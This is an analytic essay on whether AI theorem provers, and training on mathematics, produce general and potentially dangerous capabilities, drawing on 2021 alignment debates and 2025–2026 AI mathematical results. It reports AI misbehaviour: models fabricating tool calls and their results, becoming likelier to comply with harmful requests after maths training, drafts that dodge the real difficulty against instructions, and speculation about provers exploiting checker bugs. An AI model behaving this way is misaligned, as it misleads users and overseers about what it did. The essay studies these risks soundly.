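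Accuracy learned in mathematics might also carry over to other fields. Carl Shulman, commenting on *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty* (2021), pointed out that fewer errors per step could bring disproportionate gains in programming, strategy and persuasion. A reasoner that makes a mistake in 1% of its steps has a 37% chance of completing 100 steps correctly. If it cuts its error rate to 0.1%, the chance rises to 90%. Hard mathematics seems to be excellent practice for avoiding mistakes, but a prover that works in Lean has less need to learn to avoid them, because Lean catches them.

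Better reasoning does not supply missing facts about the world. The axioms of mathematics do not imply that people sleep at night or that banks exist. Ngo argued that a system that memorises more and more patterns must begin to understand them abstractly, and that it gradually develops a model of the world when the patterns come from the world. By that argument, a system whose patterns all come from Lean should develop a model of Lean.

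In the chat, Ngo asked how much extra reward an AI that designs microscopic machines would get from modelling people, compared with improving its designs. A prover rewarded only when Lean accepts its proofs would presumably get very little from modelling people. Yudkowsky replied that evolution rewarded humans for toolmaking and scheming, not for building nuclear power plants, yet the resulting brains could also build reactors. This is a good argument that problem-solving methods can carry over to new tasks, but the people who built reactors also had eyes, laboratories and libraries. A strictly mathematics-only system has no comparable source of information about the world.

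Yudkowsky suggested that a mathematics-only AI might get some relevant practice. Scientists infer the hidden causes of what they observe, and he thought people do something similar in mathematics, perhaps unavoidably. But he agreed that pure mathematics lacks important structural features of more dangerous tasks, because it does not describe objects on Earth.

Ngo distinguished between being able to solve problems and using that ability to pursue goals. He imagined a planner that takes a hypothetical situation and a goal and only prints a plan. Yudkowsky answered that anyone could make this planner very dangerous by giving it the real situation as its hypothetical one, without changing anything else. When Soares observed that printing a plan is different from executing one, Yudkowsky replied that the planner was "only one line of outer shell command away" from executing it.

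He was right that a system's lack of desires is little comfort if it can already plan about the world. But to turn a prover into such a planner, someone would first have to describe the world to it. Soares raised this difficulty about using a prover for alignment, but it also protects people from a prover that knows only mathematics. It gives no protection against a language model fine-tuned on proofs, because such a model has already read a great deal about the world.

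### Red cars, Pac-Man and wasps

Separating these meanings weakens the car comparison. A blue car has the same pedals as a red one and shares the road with the same pedestrians, so someone who can drive the red car already knows how to drive the blue one. A theorem prover would need different facts and different kinds of action to persuade voters. Moving from algebra to combinatorics would be much more like changing the colour of the car. The comparison illustrates Yudkowsky's belief, but it cannot show that theorem proving and manipulation are as similar as driving two cars of different colours.

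Yudkowsky argued that people who do not know what deep reasoning involves will systematically overestimate how separate abilities are. Ngo thought there was also an opposite bias, because people who do not know how abilities work tend to lump them together. Yudkowsky agreed, and added that someone who knew nothing about eyes and ears would assume that any thinking being could both see and hear. Since people can err in either direction, it remains unknown how much theorem proving has in common with other tasks. The human case cannot settle this either, because people did not evolve to prove theorems and had to reuse abilities they already had.

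Another objection is that even perfect performance in a closed domain can be harmless. A perfect Pac-Man player eats every dot and avoids every ghost, and no knowledge of people would improve its score. Likewise, AlphaProof cannot get more reward on a given theorem than the most economical proof would give it. This is reassuring only if the domain really is closed. If a prover could get the same reward by exploiting a bug in the proof checker, its best strategies might include attacking software. The objection also concerns what a system does in its own domain, while Yudkowsky was worried about what it could do if something directed it at another.

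In an exchange in Soares's *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (2021), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith raised the possibility that an AI might make impressive plans in one domain without being able to plan in any other. His example was AlphaStar, DeepMind's player of the strategy game StarCraft. He called such planners "sphexish", after a wasp known for repeating a fixed routine even when it no longer makes sense. Soares agreed that if there were a sphexish way to build world-saving nanotechnology, it would immediately become the top priority, but he did not expect one to be feasible.

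Carlsmith uses the term "strategic awareness" for having a reasonably accurate picture of what would follow from gaining power over people. Soares also conceded that an AI able to end the danger from other AI systems might lack it, and put the odds at about even. If such a powerful system could do without strategic awareness, a theorem prover might well do without it too.

### A hair's breadth from general AI

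Soares nonetheless made a bolder claim about theorem proving than Yudkowsky did. To explain why he put the odds of artificial general intelligence (AGI) arriving by 2070 at about 85%, he wrote that fifteen years earlier people had said AGI was far off because computers could not recognise images or play Go, and that computers could now do both. He considered programming and theorem proving as possible remaining barriers, but said that "good" versions of those were "a hair's breadth away from full AGI already".

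Carlsmith objected that this assumes AI will take over most human mental work all at once. He thought AI might instead learn tasks gradually, for example by mastering short ones well before long ones. Soares conceded that he had slightly exaggerated, but said he would expect certain kinds of theorem proving to come just before the end.

He did not say which kinds, so his claim is hard to test. If a system proved a famous conjecture and was plainly not close to AGI, he could say that its theorem proving was not the relevant kind. His remark is also about timing. AGI could arrive soon after good theorem proving because the same research produces both, even if a system that could only prove theorems remained as limited as AlphaStar.

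### What each side would predict

Ngo wrote that systems much less general than people had expected had mastered chess, Go, StarCraft and protein folding. He thought this would continue until AI was superhuman at theorem proving, programming, many other white-collar jobs and many kinds of science. Yudkowsky commented that he was "pretty fine" with an AI proving the Riemann hypothesis before the world ended. He did not expect an AI that could safely design nanomachinery, which he considered a different order of problem. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis in 2026 therefore refutes neither view.

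Ngo and Yudkowsky disagree more about what else a successful prover could do. In the chat, they discussed testing for shallow learning by giving a system a problem slightly outside its training data and seeing whether it fails. Yudkowsky said he would have liked to predict that a language model could learn to multiply 27 by 18 without being able to find the area of a rectangle 27 metres by 18. But Codex, OpenAI's code-writing model, had already suggested that those two abilities were closely related.

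If Yudkowsky is right, a prover that solves hard problems through deep understanding should need little further training to become good at tasks very unlike mathematics. Ngo's view suggests that it will perform worse as tasks become less like mathematics. He expected this especially for jobs that take weeks, because an AI might reason powerfully for a few hours and still lose track of its task if nobody had trained it to remember. He said a chief executive needs long-term memory, motivation and long-term consistency, while mathematics relies more on recognising patterns.

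If a general model solves an open problem, both Yudkowsky and Ngo can explain the result. Yudkowsky can say that the problem required generality, and Ngo can say that the developers used a general model because they already had one. A prover with purely formal training would provide much more informative evidence. If it settled a major open problem, researchers could then train it and an untrained network of the same design on an unrelated planning task. If the prover learned no faster than the other network, that would be strong evidence against Yudkowsky's claim about shared methods. If it learned much faster, Ngo's idea of a deep but narrow mathematician would look less plausible.

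Alternatively, general models might solve such problems while purely formal provers with the same computing power never do. That would suggest that hard mathematics requires something from outside formal mathematics. But it might require only the books and papers in which mathematicians explain what they have tried, and a system could learn a lot from those without becoming any better at running a company.

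## What kinds of AI system have solved open problems in mathematics?

None of the AI systems behind the major results of 2025 and 2026 learned from formal mathematics alone, so nobody has yet run the cleanest test of Yudkowsky's argument. Some of these results came from specialised provers and search programs, several of which contain a general language model. The most important results came from general models that also write software and work as agents.

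### Specialised provers and search programs

AlphaProof used test-time reinforcement learning for the hardest contest problems. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) lists this method as one of two core ideas in AlphaProof's training. When the system cannot solve a problem, it attempts many variants and trains on its successes until it can prove the original, which makes it an expert in a very small area of mathematics.

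AlphaEvolve, also from Google DeepMind, suits problems whose answer is an object that a computer can score, such as the largest arrangement of points that avoids some pattern. Gemini writes Python programs that build such objects, and an evolutionary search keeps the better programs and varies them. The system does not write proofs. Quanta Magazine reported that Terence Tao and three colleagues tried it on 67 problems. It slightly improved the best known answer on 23, matched it on 36 and fell short on the other eight.

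AlphaEvolve's most surprising find was an accident. Five mathematicians were using it to find pairs of card orderings that maximise a certain measure of complexity. When the number of cards was a power of two, the program AlphaEvolve had written shrank to about five lines. The mathematicians had to study those lines themselves to discover that the orderings lying between such a pair form a high-dimensional cube, a structure that people had overlooked for 50 years.

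*Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov et al., 2026) describes an agent that combines AlphaProof with an evolutionary search. A person supplies a theorem in Lean without its proof. Gemini drafts a proof and marks the gaps with "sorry", a placeholder that Lean accepts temporarily. AlphaProof tries to fill each gap and returns a proof, a disproof or a failure, and Gemini revises the draft. Because Lean's check doesn't measure how close a draft is to a complete proof, a cheaper version of Gemini compares the drafts and rates them using a system like the one for chess players, so that the search can build on the best ones.

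One of its successes concerns two sets of whole numbers. The first contains the numbers that use only the digits 0 and 1 in base 3, and the second contains those that use only 0 and 1 in base 4. Mathematicians had wondered since 1996 whether the sums of one number from each set always make up at least some fixed positive fraction of the whole numbers, however far one counts.

A small case shows why the answer might be no. The first set has no members between 121 and 243, and the second has none between 85 and 256. The largest sum using only members below these gaps is 121 + 85 = 206, and the next sum is 243, so the numbers from 207 to 242 are all missing. The two gaps end at nearly the same point because 3⁵ = 243 is close to 4⁴ = 256. Other powers of 3 and 4 are even closer, and the agent proved that gaps at many such scales make the sums arbitrarily rare.

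In a sample run on this problem, AlphaProof proved three of the four goals that Gemini gave it but failed on the central one. Gemini classified that goal as too large and split it into smaller lemmas, including one about powers of 3 and 4 that nearly coincide. AlphaProof then proved everything. Gemini, the general model, chose the lemmas, the step where a good choice saves the most searching, and AlphaProof, the specialised prover, did the more local work of proving them.

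The agent solved nine of the 353 open Erdős problems it tried, at a cost of a few hundred dollars each, and proved 44 of 492 conjectures from an online encyclopedia of number sequences. Its failed drafts often left the whole difficulty in a single lemma that restated the theorem, even when its instructions forbade this. Others relied on supposedly established results that do not exist.

Start-ups have built provers too. Harmonic's Aristotle combines a search program for Lean with a language model that drafts informal arguments and breaks them into lemmas. Another company, Physical Superintelligence, announced a proof of Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis's 2009 conjecture about quantum computing, according to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*. Axiom Math has concentrated on formalisation, the translation of known mathematics into a language like Lean's. Its largest project covers the classification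 of finite simple groups, a theorem whose proof fills tens of thousands of pages.

### What the specialised parts add

The best direct comparison of specialised and general provers comes from Tsoukalas and colleagues. After their agent solved nine Erdős problems, they gave the same problems to a much simpler version without AlphaProof or a shared pool of drafts. Gemini wrote proofs, Lean checked them and Gemini tried again. The simpler version also solved all nine, although it cost more on the harder ones. The researchers see a shift from specially trained systems to simple loops around general models.

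However, they chose these nine problems because the full agent had already solved them, so the comparison could not reveal a problem that only the simple version can solve. Every version they compared also contained Gemini, which is a bigger limitation for the question of whether mathematics needs generality. The experiment shows that Gemini can solve these problems without AlphaProof, though at a cost, but not how far AlphaProof would get without Gemini.

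*LeanMarathon* (2026) reports another comparison, in which AI systems tried to formalise two recent papers about Erdős problems. LeanMarathon is a harness, a program that organises the work of AI agents over a long project. It formalised all seven target theorems, while Aristotle failed on both papers after tens of hours. People or other AI systems had already found the proofs, so the difference may reflect the ability to organise a long project more than mathematical talent.

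Standard benchmarks are no longer much help, because the best provers now solve nearly every problem in them.

### General models

Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them* reports that an internal OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture in May 2026. The conjecture concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. OpenAI's next model, Astra, produced its ten advances in August. The tokens needed to find all ten would have cost roughly $2,000, according to the announcement that Mowshowitz quotes.

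Another case later in August involved Claude. Anthropic describes how Jarred Sumner, an employee who is not a mathematician, told an unreleased version of Claude to "take a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis. The Riemann zeta function equals zero at certain inputs, called its zeros. The hypothesis is that all the zeros that govern how the prime numbers are spread out lie on a single line. Mathematicians had proved this for at least 41.6% of those zeros.

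Claude tried 650 ideas, and none worked. Sumner asked it to try again, and it spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 subagents, copies of the model that each worked on part of the job. They ran 2,400 shell commands, wrote hundreds of Python scripts, tested ideas against known zeros and reviewed each other's work. Sumner mostly sent messages such as "keep going". Claude did not prove the hypothesis, but it raised the figure from 41.6% to 67.2%.

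The proof combines existing work by several number theorists. Claude set up an algebraic object in which zeros on the line contribute positive directions and zeros off the line contribute negative ones, then used an inequality to show that there must be many positive directions. A simple inequality of this type concerns a list of real numbers whose sum S is positive and whose squares add up to Q:

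$$\text{number of positive entries} \;\ge\; \frac{S^2}{Q}.$$

If 100 numbers add up to 80 and their squares add up to 100, at least 64 of them are positive. This can be proved from the two sums, without checking any individual number.

Anthropic did not expect these techniques to lead to a proof of the whole hypothesis. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* judged the hypothesis no closer to a solution than it had been a week earlier.

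### Hundreds of results from single prompts

On October 6, OpenAI released 372 results on open problems, a count that later rose to 377. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reviews the release. OpenAI had given an unreleased model about 4,000 problems, so the model made progress on roughly one in eleven. The company counted 63% of the results as full solutions and another 27% as solutions of special cases. About 40% came with complete Lean proofs. By October 10, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others.

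An average result took about three hours of the computing available to an ordinary ChatGPT Pro subscriber, which Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate costs $100 to $1,000. That is too little computing to run the huge teams of agents behind some other AI results. Only 21% of the results were counterexamples, so the model did not succeed mainly by searching for odd cases that break a conjecture.

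One result, on the Riemann hypothesis, did not come from the standard procedure. The hypothesis says that the nontrivial zeros of the Riemann zeta function all have real part 1/2. Mathematicians already knew that the real parts lie between 0 and 1. OpenAI's model proved that none is greater than 7/8, which by symmetry means that none is less than 1/8. Nobody had previously ruled out zeros in any strip of fixed width, however thin. Leech and colleagues quote the number theorist Frank Calegari, who said that no one had imagined proving this without also proving the full hypothesis.

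### How Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis

The full proof came six weeks later and took much more human guidance. Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, had prepared for the problem since he was a student. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites Quanta Magazine's contrast between Alpöge's months of repeated, expert-guided work with Claude and OpenAI's October results, most of which came from a single prompt.

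The argument is based on a method that Sergei Stepanov used on a simpler version of the problem, about equations over number systems with finitely many elements. To show that an equation has few solutions, he built a polynomial that is zero at every solution, with each zero repeated many times. For example, (x − 1)³ has a zero at 1 that repeats three times. A polynomial of degree d has at most d/m zeros that each repeat m times, so more repetition gives a tighter limit on the number of solutions.

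The difficulty is that ordinary whole numbers have no obvious counterpart to a repeated zero. Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, says Alpöge credits Claude with the decisive idea, which was to imitate repetition with a chain of theta lifts, operations that carry highly symmetric functions from one setting to another. The chain's length grows like the square root of the range of primes under study, so primes up to a million would require on the order of a thousand lifts.

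*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a statement in which Alpöge says that he steered the work to the right setting by analogy with a toy problem, and that Claude then went far beyond him. Maier notes that Alpöge has not yet mastered large parts of the proof. So Alpöge chose the direction and the analogy to pursue, while Claude supplied the central idea and the technical command of fields that Alpöge did not know well. They released the proof as Lean code, which several independent kernels accepted.

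The result that took the most guidance built partly on OpenAI's October release, which took the least. Alpöge's timeline of the discovery runs from October 6 to November 16 and begins with an argument from that release.

### Two results about computation

Three days after Alpöge's announcement, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, as Scott Aaronson reported in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). This is an algebraic relative of the famous P versus NP problem, and it had been open since the late 1970s. It compares two numbers that one can calculate from a square grid, or matrix. For a grid with a and b in the top row and c and d in the bottom row, they are

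$$\text{determinant} = ad - bc, \qquad \text{permanent} = ad + bc.$$

On large grids, the minus signs in the determinant allow shortcuts, so a computer can find the determinant of a grid with n rows in about n³ operations. The new proofs show that the permanent has no comparable shortcut, and that the number of additions and multiplications it needs grows faster than any fixed power of n.

The next day, OpenAI released a proof that the exponent of matrix multiplication is exactly 9/4. The schoolbook method for multiplying two n-by-n matrices takes about n³ operations. Decades of work had lowered the exponent from 3 to about 2.37, and many researchers expected it to reach 2. Andreas Maier explains in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (2026) that OpenAI published a method with exponent 9/4 in October and, in November, the proof that no method can do better.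 For matrices with 10,000 rows, n³ is a trillion and n^(9/4) is a billion. Real programs may gain much less, because the exponent ignores constant factors, which can be enormous.

djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, gives a sense of the scale. The analysis ranks open problems by how often papers mention them, and it counts 32 of the top 100 as resolved in the previous six months. That is more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025, when the best single year saw four. Among the top 300, counterexamples make up a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. So it is no longer plausible that AI is merely picking off problems that suit brute-force search.

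### A choice or a necessity?

The laboratories that got these results train their models on all subjects because they want to sell one model for every kind of work, so general models have had the largest budgets and the most attention. A prover trained only on mathematics might do as well if a company spent as much on it, but no one has tried. The results therefore don't show that hard mathematics requires a general model.

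A better question is which general abilities each result required. For its result on the zeta zeros, Claude had to know work scattered across the literature, run numerical experiments and keep dozens of agents working on one project. It also downloaded 54 papers to check that the result was new. None of this required knowing about banks or elections. A restricted system could get some of these abilities in other ways, for instance by using computer algebra software of the kind that Sarma and Hay want to make reliable.

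The literature used to be a more serious obstacle, since most mathematics existed only in prose, but this is changing quickly. Axiom Math has formalised the classification of finite simple groups, a huge textbook of algebraic geometry, and the Weil conjectures, which are close relatives of the Riemann hypothesis. The Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis adds about 819,000 theorems and lemmas, and Maier reports that its code contains no comments. A developer could soon train a prover on much of known mathematics with almost no ordinary language.

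Such a prover would still lack the ordinary language in which Alpöge and Claude constantly discussed analogies and half-formed plans. Lean cannot express the thought that one problem feels like another, and a formal library leaves out mathematicians' failed attempts. How much a prover needs these things is unknown. AlphaProof's dependence on Gemini for good lemmas suggests that they matter, though a larger formal prover might learn to choose its own lemmas.

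The ability to write software looks harder to remove from a mathematical AI system. AlphaEvolve works entirely through programs, and Claude's subagents wrote hundreds of them. Even a prover restricted to Lean writes code, because Lean is a programming language.

### The record against the predictions of 2021

Yudkowsky's forecast that AI good enough for hard mathematics would also be general has held up well. The systems that proved the most famous conjectures can also write software and draft business plans. But these models were general before anyone tried them on the Riemann hypothesis, so their success does not test his argument that training on hard problems produces generality.

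AlphaProof, the closest thing to his "shallow mind", got its best results on open problems when used together with Gemini. This is only weak evidence against the shallow approach, because much less money has gone into it.

Ngo's deep but narrow AI mathematician has not appeared either. He was right that AI could far outdo people at proving theorems before it took over most other work. OpenAI's three-hour results fit his view that mathematics needs less long-term consistency than running a company. Claude's formalisation of Fermat's last theorem fits it less well, because a swarm of agents had to keep a single project coherent for 11 days. By November, Anthropic had cut the time to 30 hours.

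Yudkowsky sounded more alarmed when an AI proved the Riemann hypothesis than he had when discussing the possibility in 2021. In comments that Mowshowitz quotes, he called it the mathematical result people had most often named in advance as a warning sign, and noted that just a week earlier forecasters had still expected it in 2035. He argued that the methods behind it should "make AI very good at anything you can definitely test", including improving AI.

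Unlike the argument he made to Ngo, this one concerns how a prover is trained rather than what it can do once trained. Suppose a laboratory learns to train an excellent prover by rewarding it whenever Lean accepts a proof. The laboratory could then train a second system the same way, rewarding it whenever a change to some training code makes an AI learn faster. The second system could be dangerous even if the prover had learned only mathematics.

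## Does training a model on mathematics make it more capable at other tasks?

Researchers can already test part of Yudkowsky's argument by training an existing language model further on mathematics alone and checking whether it improves at other tasks. If mathematics shares its methods with those tasks, the model should improve. It often does, but the models in these experiments had all already been trained on a great deal of general text, so it is hard to tell what the mathematics contributed.

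### The Transferability Index

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, compared more than 20 openly available reasoning models with the models that their developers had started from. They used tests of mathematics, tests of other reasoning (science, medicine, programming and planning) and tests that need little reasoning, such as following instructions about format. For each group of n tests, they calculated the average relative gain

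$$G = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{t_i - s_i}{s_i},$$

where $s_i$ is the starting model's score on test i and $t_i$ is the reasoning model's. The Transferability Index for other reasoning compares the gain there with the gain in mathematics:

$$\mathrm{TI}_{\text{other}} = 100 \times \frac{G_{\text{other}}}{G_{\text{math}}}.$$

A second index does the same for tests that need little reasoning. If a model has improved at mathematics, a positive index means it also improved elsewhere.

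LIMO-32B is a general chat model fine-tuned on 817 worked solutions to mathematical problems. Fine-tuning raised its score on AIME 2024, an American school competition, from 16.7% to 56.7%, a relative gain of 240%. It gained 175%, 8% and 40% on the other three mathematics tests, so its average gain across all four was 115.8%. Outside mathematics, it gained 54% on graduate-level science questions, 20% on programming and 8% on planning, and lost 4% on medical exam questions. These changes average 19.5%, which is 16.8% of the mathematics average, so the index is 16.8. The model got slightly worse at all four tests that need little reasoning, for an index of −6.7.

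### The same problems, taught in two ways

LIMO learned by supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate solutions that someone else wrote. Other models in the comparison used reinforcement learning, which rewarded correct final answers. All nine fine-tuned models that Huan and colleagues list got worse on average at the tests that need little reasoning, while five of the six that used reinforcement learning improved. But the models also differed in size and training data, and some had trained on more than mathematics.

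Huan and colleagues therefore ran a controlled comparison. They started with Qwen3-14B-Base, a language model that had not yet learned to act as an assistant, and about 47,000 mathematical problems. One copy imitated solutions by a larger model, and another used reinforcement learning. These are some of the scores, in percent:

| Test | Before | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
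| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 13.0 | 52.0 | 55.7 |
| GPQA (science) | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| ACPBench (planning) | 10.7 | 68.6 | 65.4 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |

Both copies became far better at mathematics, but imitation damaged other abilities. When asked for a resignation email, the copy trained by imitation kept going over the instructions for more than 3,000 tokens, while the copy trained by reinforcement learning just wrote the email. Reinforcement learning probably does less damage because it strengthens answers the model already gives, whereas imitation forces the model to write like another model.

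The most striking result in the table, the gain in planning, is also the least trustworthy. Without the planning test, the index for the model trained with reinforcement learning falls from about 80 to 15. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested the same base model on ACPBench and got 54.3%, whereas Huan and colleagues got 10.7%. The low starting score may therefore reflect how Huan and colleagues ran the test more than any inability to plan.

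### Short solutions and long ones

The style of the solutions matters too. *Does Learning Mathematical Problem-Solving Generalize to Broader Reasoning?* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) compared five kinds of mathematical training. Training on large amounts of mathematical text improved one model, originally built to write code, on six of eight general reasoning tests, but improved a second model on only four. Fine-tuning on 10 million questions and answers from mathematics, science and engineering also had mixed results.

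Fine-tuning on short worked solutions made two models worse on six of the eight tests, although one model's score on school word problems rose from 40.7% to 72.4%.

Training on long solutions, in which the writer checks and corrects earlier steps, instead improved performance on logic puzzles. LIMO was trained on 817 such solutions, and its score on a set of logic puzzles rose from 26.4% to 44.5%. Its average answer also grew from 683 tokens to 2,710. To test whether length was responsible, Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4o shorten the solutions in a similar model's mostly mathematical training set. Training on the original solutions raised the puzzle score to 37.0%, while training on the shortened ones lowered it to 21.1%.

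LIMO probably learned little about logic puzzles from 817 solutions. Zhou and colleagues think the examples switched on a habit of long reasoning, which the model then used in every subject.

The fifth kind of training, reinforcement learning, improved most of the general reasoning scores. One 32-billion-parameter model's score on questions about logical arguments rose from 54.8% to 63.9%.

### Programming

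Training on mathematics often improves programming as well. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, Qwen3-4B-Base, on 5,000 competition mathematics problems and rewarded it only for correct final answers. Its score on HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, rose from 58.5% to 82.9%, although the training problems involved almost no programming.

The gain is not reliable, though. In experiments by Zhou and colleagues, reinforcement learning raised the HumanEval score of a model already specialised in mathematics from 64.0% to 67.1%. With a fine-tuning stage before the reinforcement learning, the same model scored 50.6%, even though it did better on mathematics than the version without that stage.

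### Planning and using tools

Planning and acting matter most to whether a system is strategically inert, and researchers have measured them least. Cheng and colleagues provide some of the most recent evidence. They gave two models, Alibaba's Qwen3-14B-Base and Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT, the same reinforcement learning on 48,000 mathematical problems. The scores are again in percent:

| Test | Qwen before | Qwen after | Gemma before | Gemma after |
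|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 14.3 | 33.1 | 25.9 | 28.4 |
| CodeContests (programming) | 21.0 | 23.6 | 24.4 | 21.0 |
| ACPBench (planning) | 54.3 | 66.1 | 69.3 | 65.0 |
| ToolUse (calling software tools) | 30.9 | 22.7 | 43.3 | 52.6 |

Qwen got better at planning and worse at using tools, and Gemma did the reverse. If training on mathematics simply taught a general skill at completing tasks, both scores should have risen in both models. Gemma learned much less mathematics, which could explain smaller changes but not changes in the opposite direction.

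ACPBench is also a weak test of planning, since these researchers used its multiple-choice questions about actions and their consequences. BoxNet is harder because the model must write a plan for moving boxes to their targets. Qwen's success rate on BoxNet rose from 3.8% to 9.9%, while Gemma's fell from 9.1% to 7.3%.

Cheng and colleagues also measured how Qwen's scores grew with the computing power spent on training. Each doubling added about four points on AIME 2024, three on ACPBench and less than one on LiveCodeBench, according to their fitted curves. Curves fitted to the first 200 training steps predicted the mathematics scores well up to step 350, when the run had used nearly twice as much computing power. Predictions for programming and planning were less reliable, so a developer cannot safely infer from a model's progress in mathematics how fast it is improving at planning.

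In *Can Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning Generalize Across Diverse Domains?*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained models on mathematical problems and let them write and run Python, with up to ten rounds of tool use per problem. They then tested the models on questions from other subjects, including physics, business and philosophy.

Before this training, access to Python lowered a 7-billion-parameter model's score on those questions from 60.4% to 52.3%. The trained model scored 73.6%. Chen and colleagues conclude that it had learned patterns of tool use that do not depend on the subject.

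This is the clearest case of a skill with uses outside mathematics that a model practised only on mathematics. But every test question had a definite answer, and the only tool was a program for running calculations. Calculating the pressure of a gas in Python is very different from running a laboratory, and none of these experiments gave a model a task lasting days.

### Changes in how a model behaves

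Mathematical training can change a model's behavior as well as its skill. In *The Reasoning Trap* (2025), Yin, Sha and colleagues studied what models do when they need a tool they don't have. For example, they asked for the current time in a particular village without giving the model a clock. Some models made up a clock function and reported the time it supposedly returned, rather than admitting that they could not find out.

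The researchers used reinforcement learning to train a general chat model on GSM8K, a set of school word problems that don't involve tools. Before training, the model invented a tool in about 35% of test cases. When offered an irrelevant tool, such as a calculator for a question about the weather, it misused that tool or invented another in about 55% of cases. Both rates rose during training.

Training on tool use had a much larger effect. It raised the rate of invented tools to 90.2% when the model had to reason before acting, but only to 41.4% when it acted without reasoning. Yin, Sha and colleagues suspect that rewards for confident chains of reasoning teach a model to fill gaps with plausible inventions. Their explanation makes sense for mathematical rewards, because a check on the final answer typically gives a wrong guess the same zero as an honest "I don't know", while a correct guess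 earns a reward.

Cheng and colleagues found that both models also became less likely to refuse harmful requests. On one test, Qwen's rate of correct refusals fell from 74.0% to 66.3% and Gemma's from 77.1% to 75.9%. Gemma's drop is small enough to be noise, but both models got worse on a second test of refusals.

Even these effects can change with small differences between experiments. Qwen got worse at following instructions in this experiment, whereas Huan and colleagues found a slight improvement after very similar training.

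These results show that rewarding a model only for mathematics can change behaviour that has nothing to do with mathematics. A developer who adds such training to a general model therefore cannot assume that its earlier safety tests still hold. The results do not show a model acquiring aims of its own, so they are little evidence for or against the claim about goals.

### What the models already knew

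The main difficulty with all this evidence is that the models had already been trained on a vast amount of general text, much of it from the internet. That text included computer programs, business advice and logic puzzles, so the mathematical training may have drawn out abilities the models already had, without creating any.

One result from Yin, Fu and colleagues strongly suggests this. They trained a second copy of their small model on 5,000 ordinary conversational requests, which had no correct answers to check. Instead, a reward model, a program that predicts which responses people will prefer, scored each reply. This copy scored 79.2% on a standard mathematics test, against 79.8% for the copy trained on mathematics. On HumanEval, the scores were 82.3% and 82.9% respectively. The copy trained on mathematics kept a small advantage only on the hardest competition problems.

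If training on conversation improves mathematics and programming as much as training on mathematics does, the gains probably have little to do with anything special about mathematics. The researchers point out that the reward model may give higher scores to good reasoning, so conversational training could have taught some reasoning too. But most of the gain in mathematics and programming came with only 1,000 requests, which is very little material for learning either subject.

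Another way to look for hidden abilities is to give a model many attempts at each problem. If it solves a problem with probability p on each try, its chance of at least one success in N tries is

$$1-(1-p)^N.$$

A problem that the model solves once in a thousand tries looks impossible in an ordinary test, but the model has a 64% chance of solving it at least once in 1,024 attempts.

Before its mathematical training, Qwen solved 15.7% of the AIME 2024 problems on a single attempt and 90.0% at least once in 1,024 attempts. After training, these figures were 33.5% and 83.3%. So training made the model much more reliable, but slightly reduced the number of problems it solved at least once. Some of the successes may be lucky guesses, because the answers are whole numbers below 1,000, but the pattern is what one would expect if training mostly favours some existing methods over others.

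Cheng and colleagues have a mathematical model of this process. Suppose a language model approaches a new kind of problem with method A half of the time, method B 30% of the time and method C 20% of the time. Mathematical training has rewarded A and B equally and has never rewarded C. In the idealised model, C disappears while A and B keep their relative proportions, so the share of B becomes

$$\frac{0.3}{0.5+0.3} = 37.5\%.$$

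Training on mathematics has helped if only B works on the new problem, but if only C works, the model can no longer solve a problem it used to solve one time in five. This would explain why the same training improves some abilities and damages others, and why Qwen and Gemma, which started with different tendencies, changed in different ways.

Some evidence suggests that training did more than rearrange methods Qwen already had. On BoxNet, the share of problems that Qwen solved at least once in 1,024 attempts rose from 34% to 51% after training. Cheng and colleagues also compared the original and trained models on 240 questions, using 16 solutions per question from each model. They found that 12.7% of the trained model's solutions used a method that appeared in none of the original model's 16 solutions to the same question.

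But a method that the original model uses once in 50 attempts has a 72% chance of not appearing in 16 samples. And if training raises the chance of solving a problem on each attempt from one in ten thousand to one in a hundred, the model will almost certainly solve it within 1,024 attempts, even if it looked out of reach before. These results are therefore compatible with new abilities but do not establish them.

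For a language model fine-tuned on mathematics, it hardly matters for safety whether training creates abilities or draws out existing ones. Yin, Fu and colleagues trained their small model in about three hours on a single machine with eight processors. If so little training can bring out an ability to program, people should treat the model as already having that ability, whatever its developers built it for. But a prover trained only on formal proofs has never read business advice or computer manuals, and the scores in these experiments give little reason to think that it would improve at tasks that depend on such knowledge.

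### A model with nothing to draw out

Even the "mathematics-only" stages of these experiments were less purely mathematical than a formal prover's training, because the problems and most of the reasoning were in ordinary language. A model that practises on such problems also practises reading questions and writing arguments in English, which should help with almost any written test.

The clean test would compare how a prover trained only on formal proofs and an untrained network of the same design learn an unrelated task, such as planning parcel deliveries. The prover would not have been trained on English, so researchers would have to describe the roads, vans and parcels in symbols.

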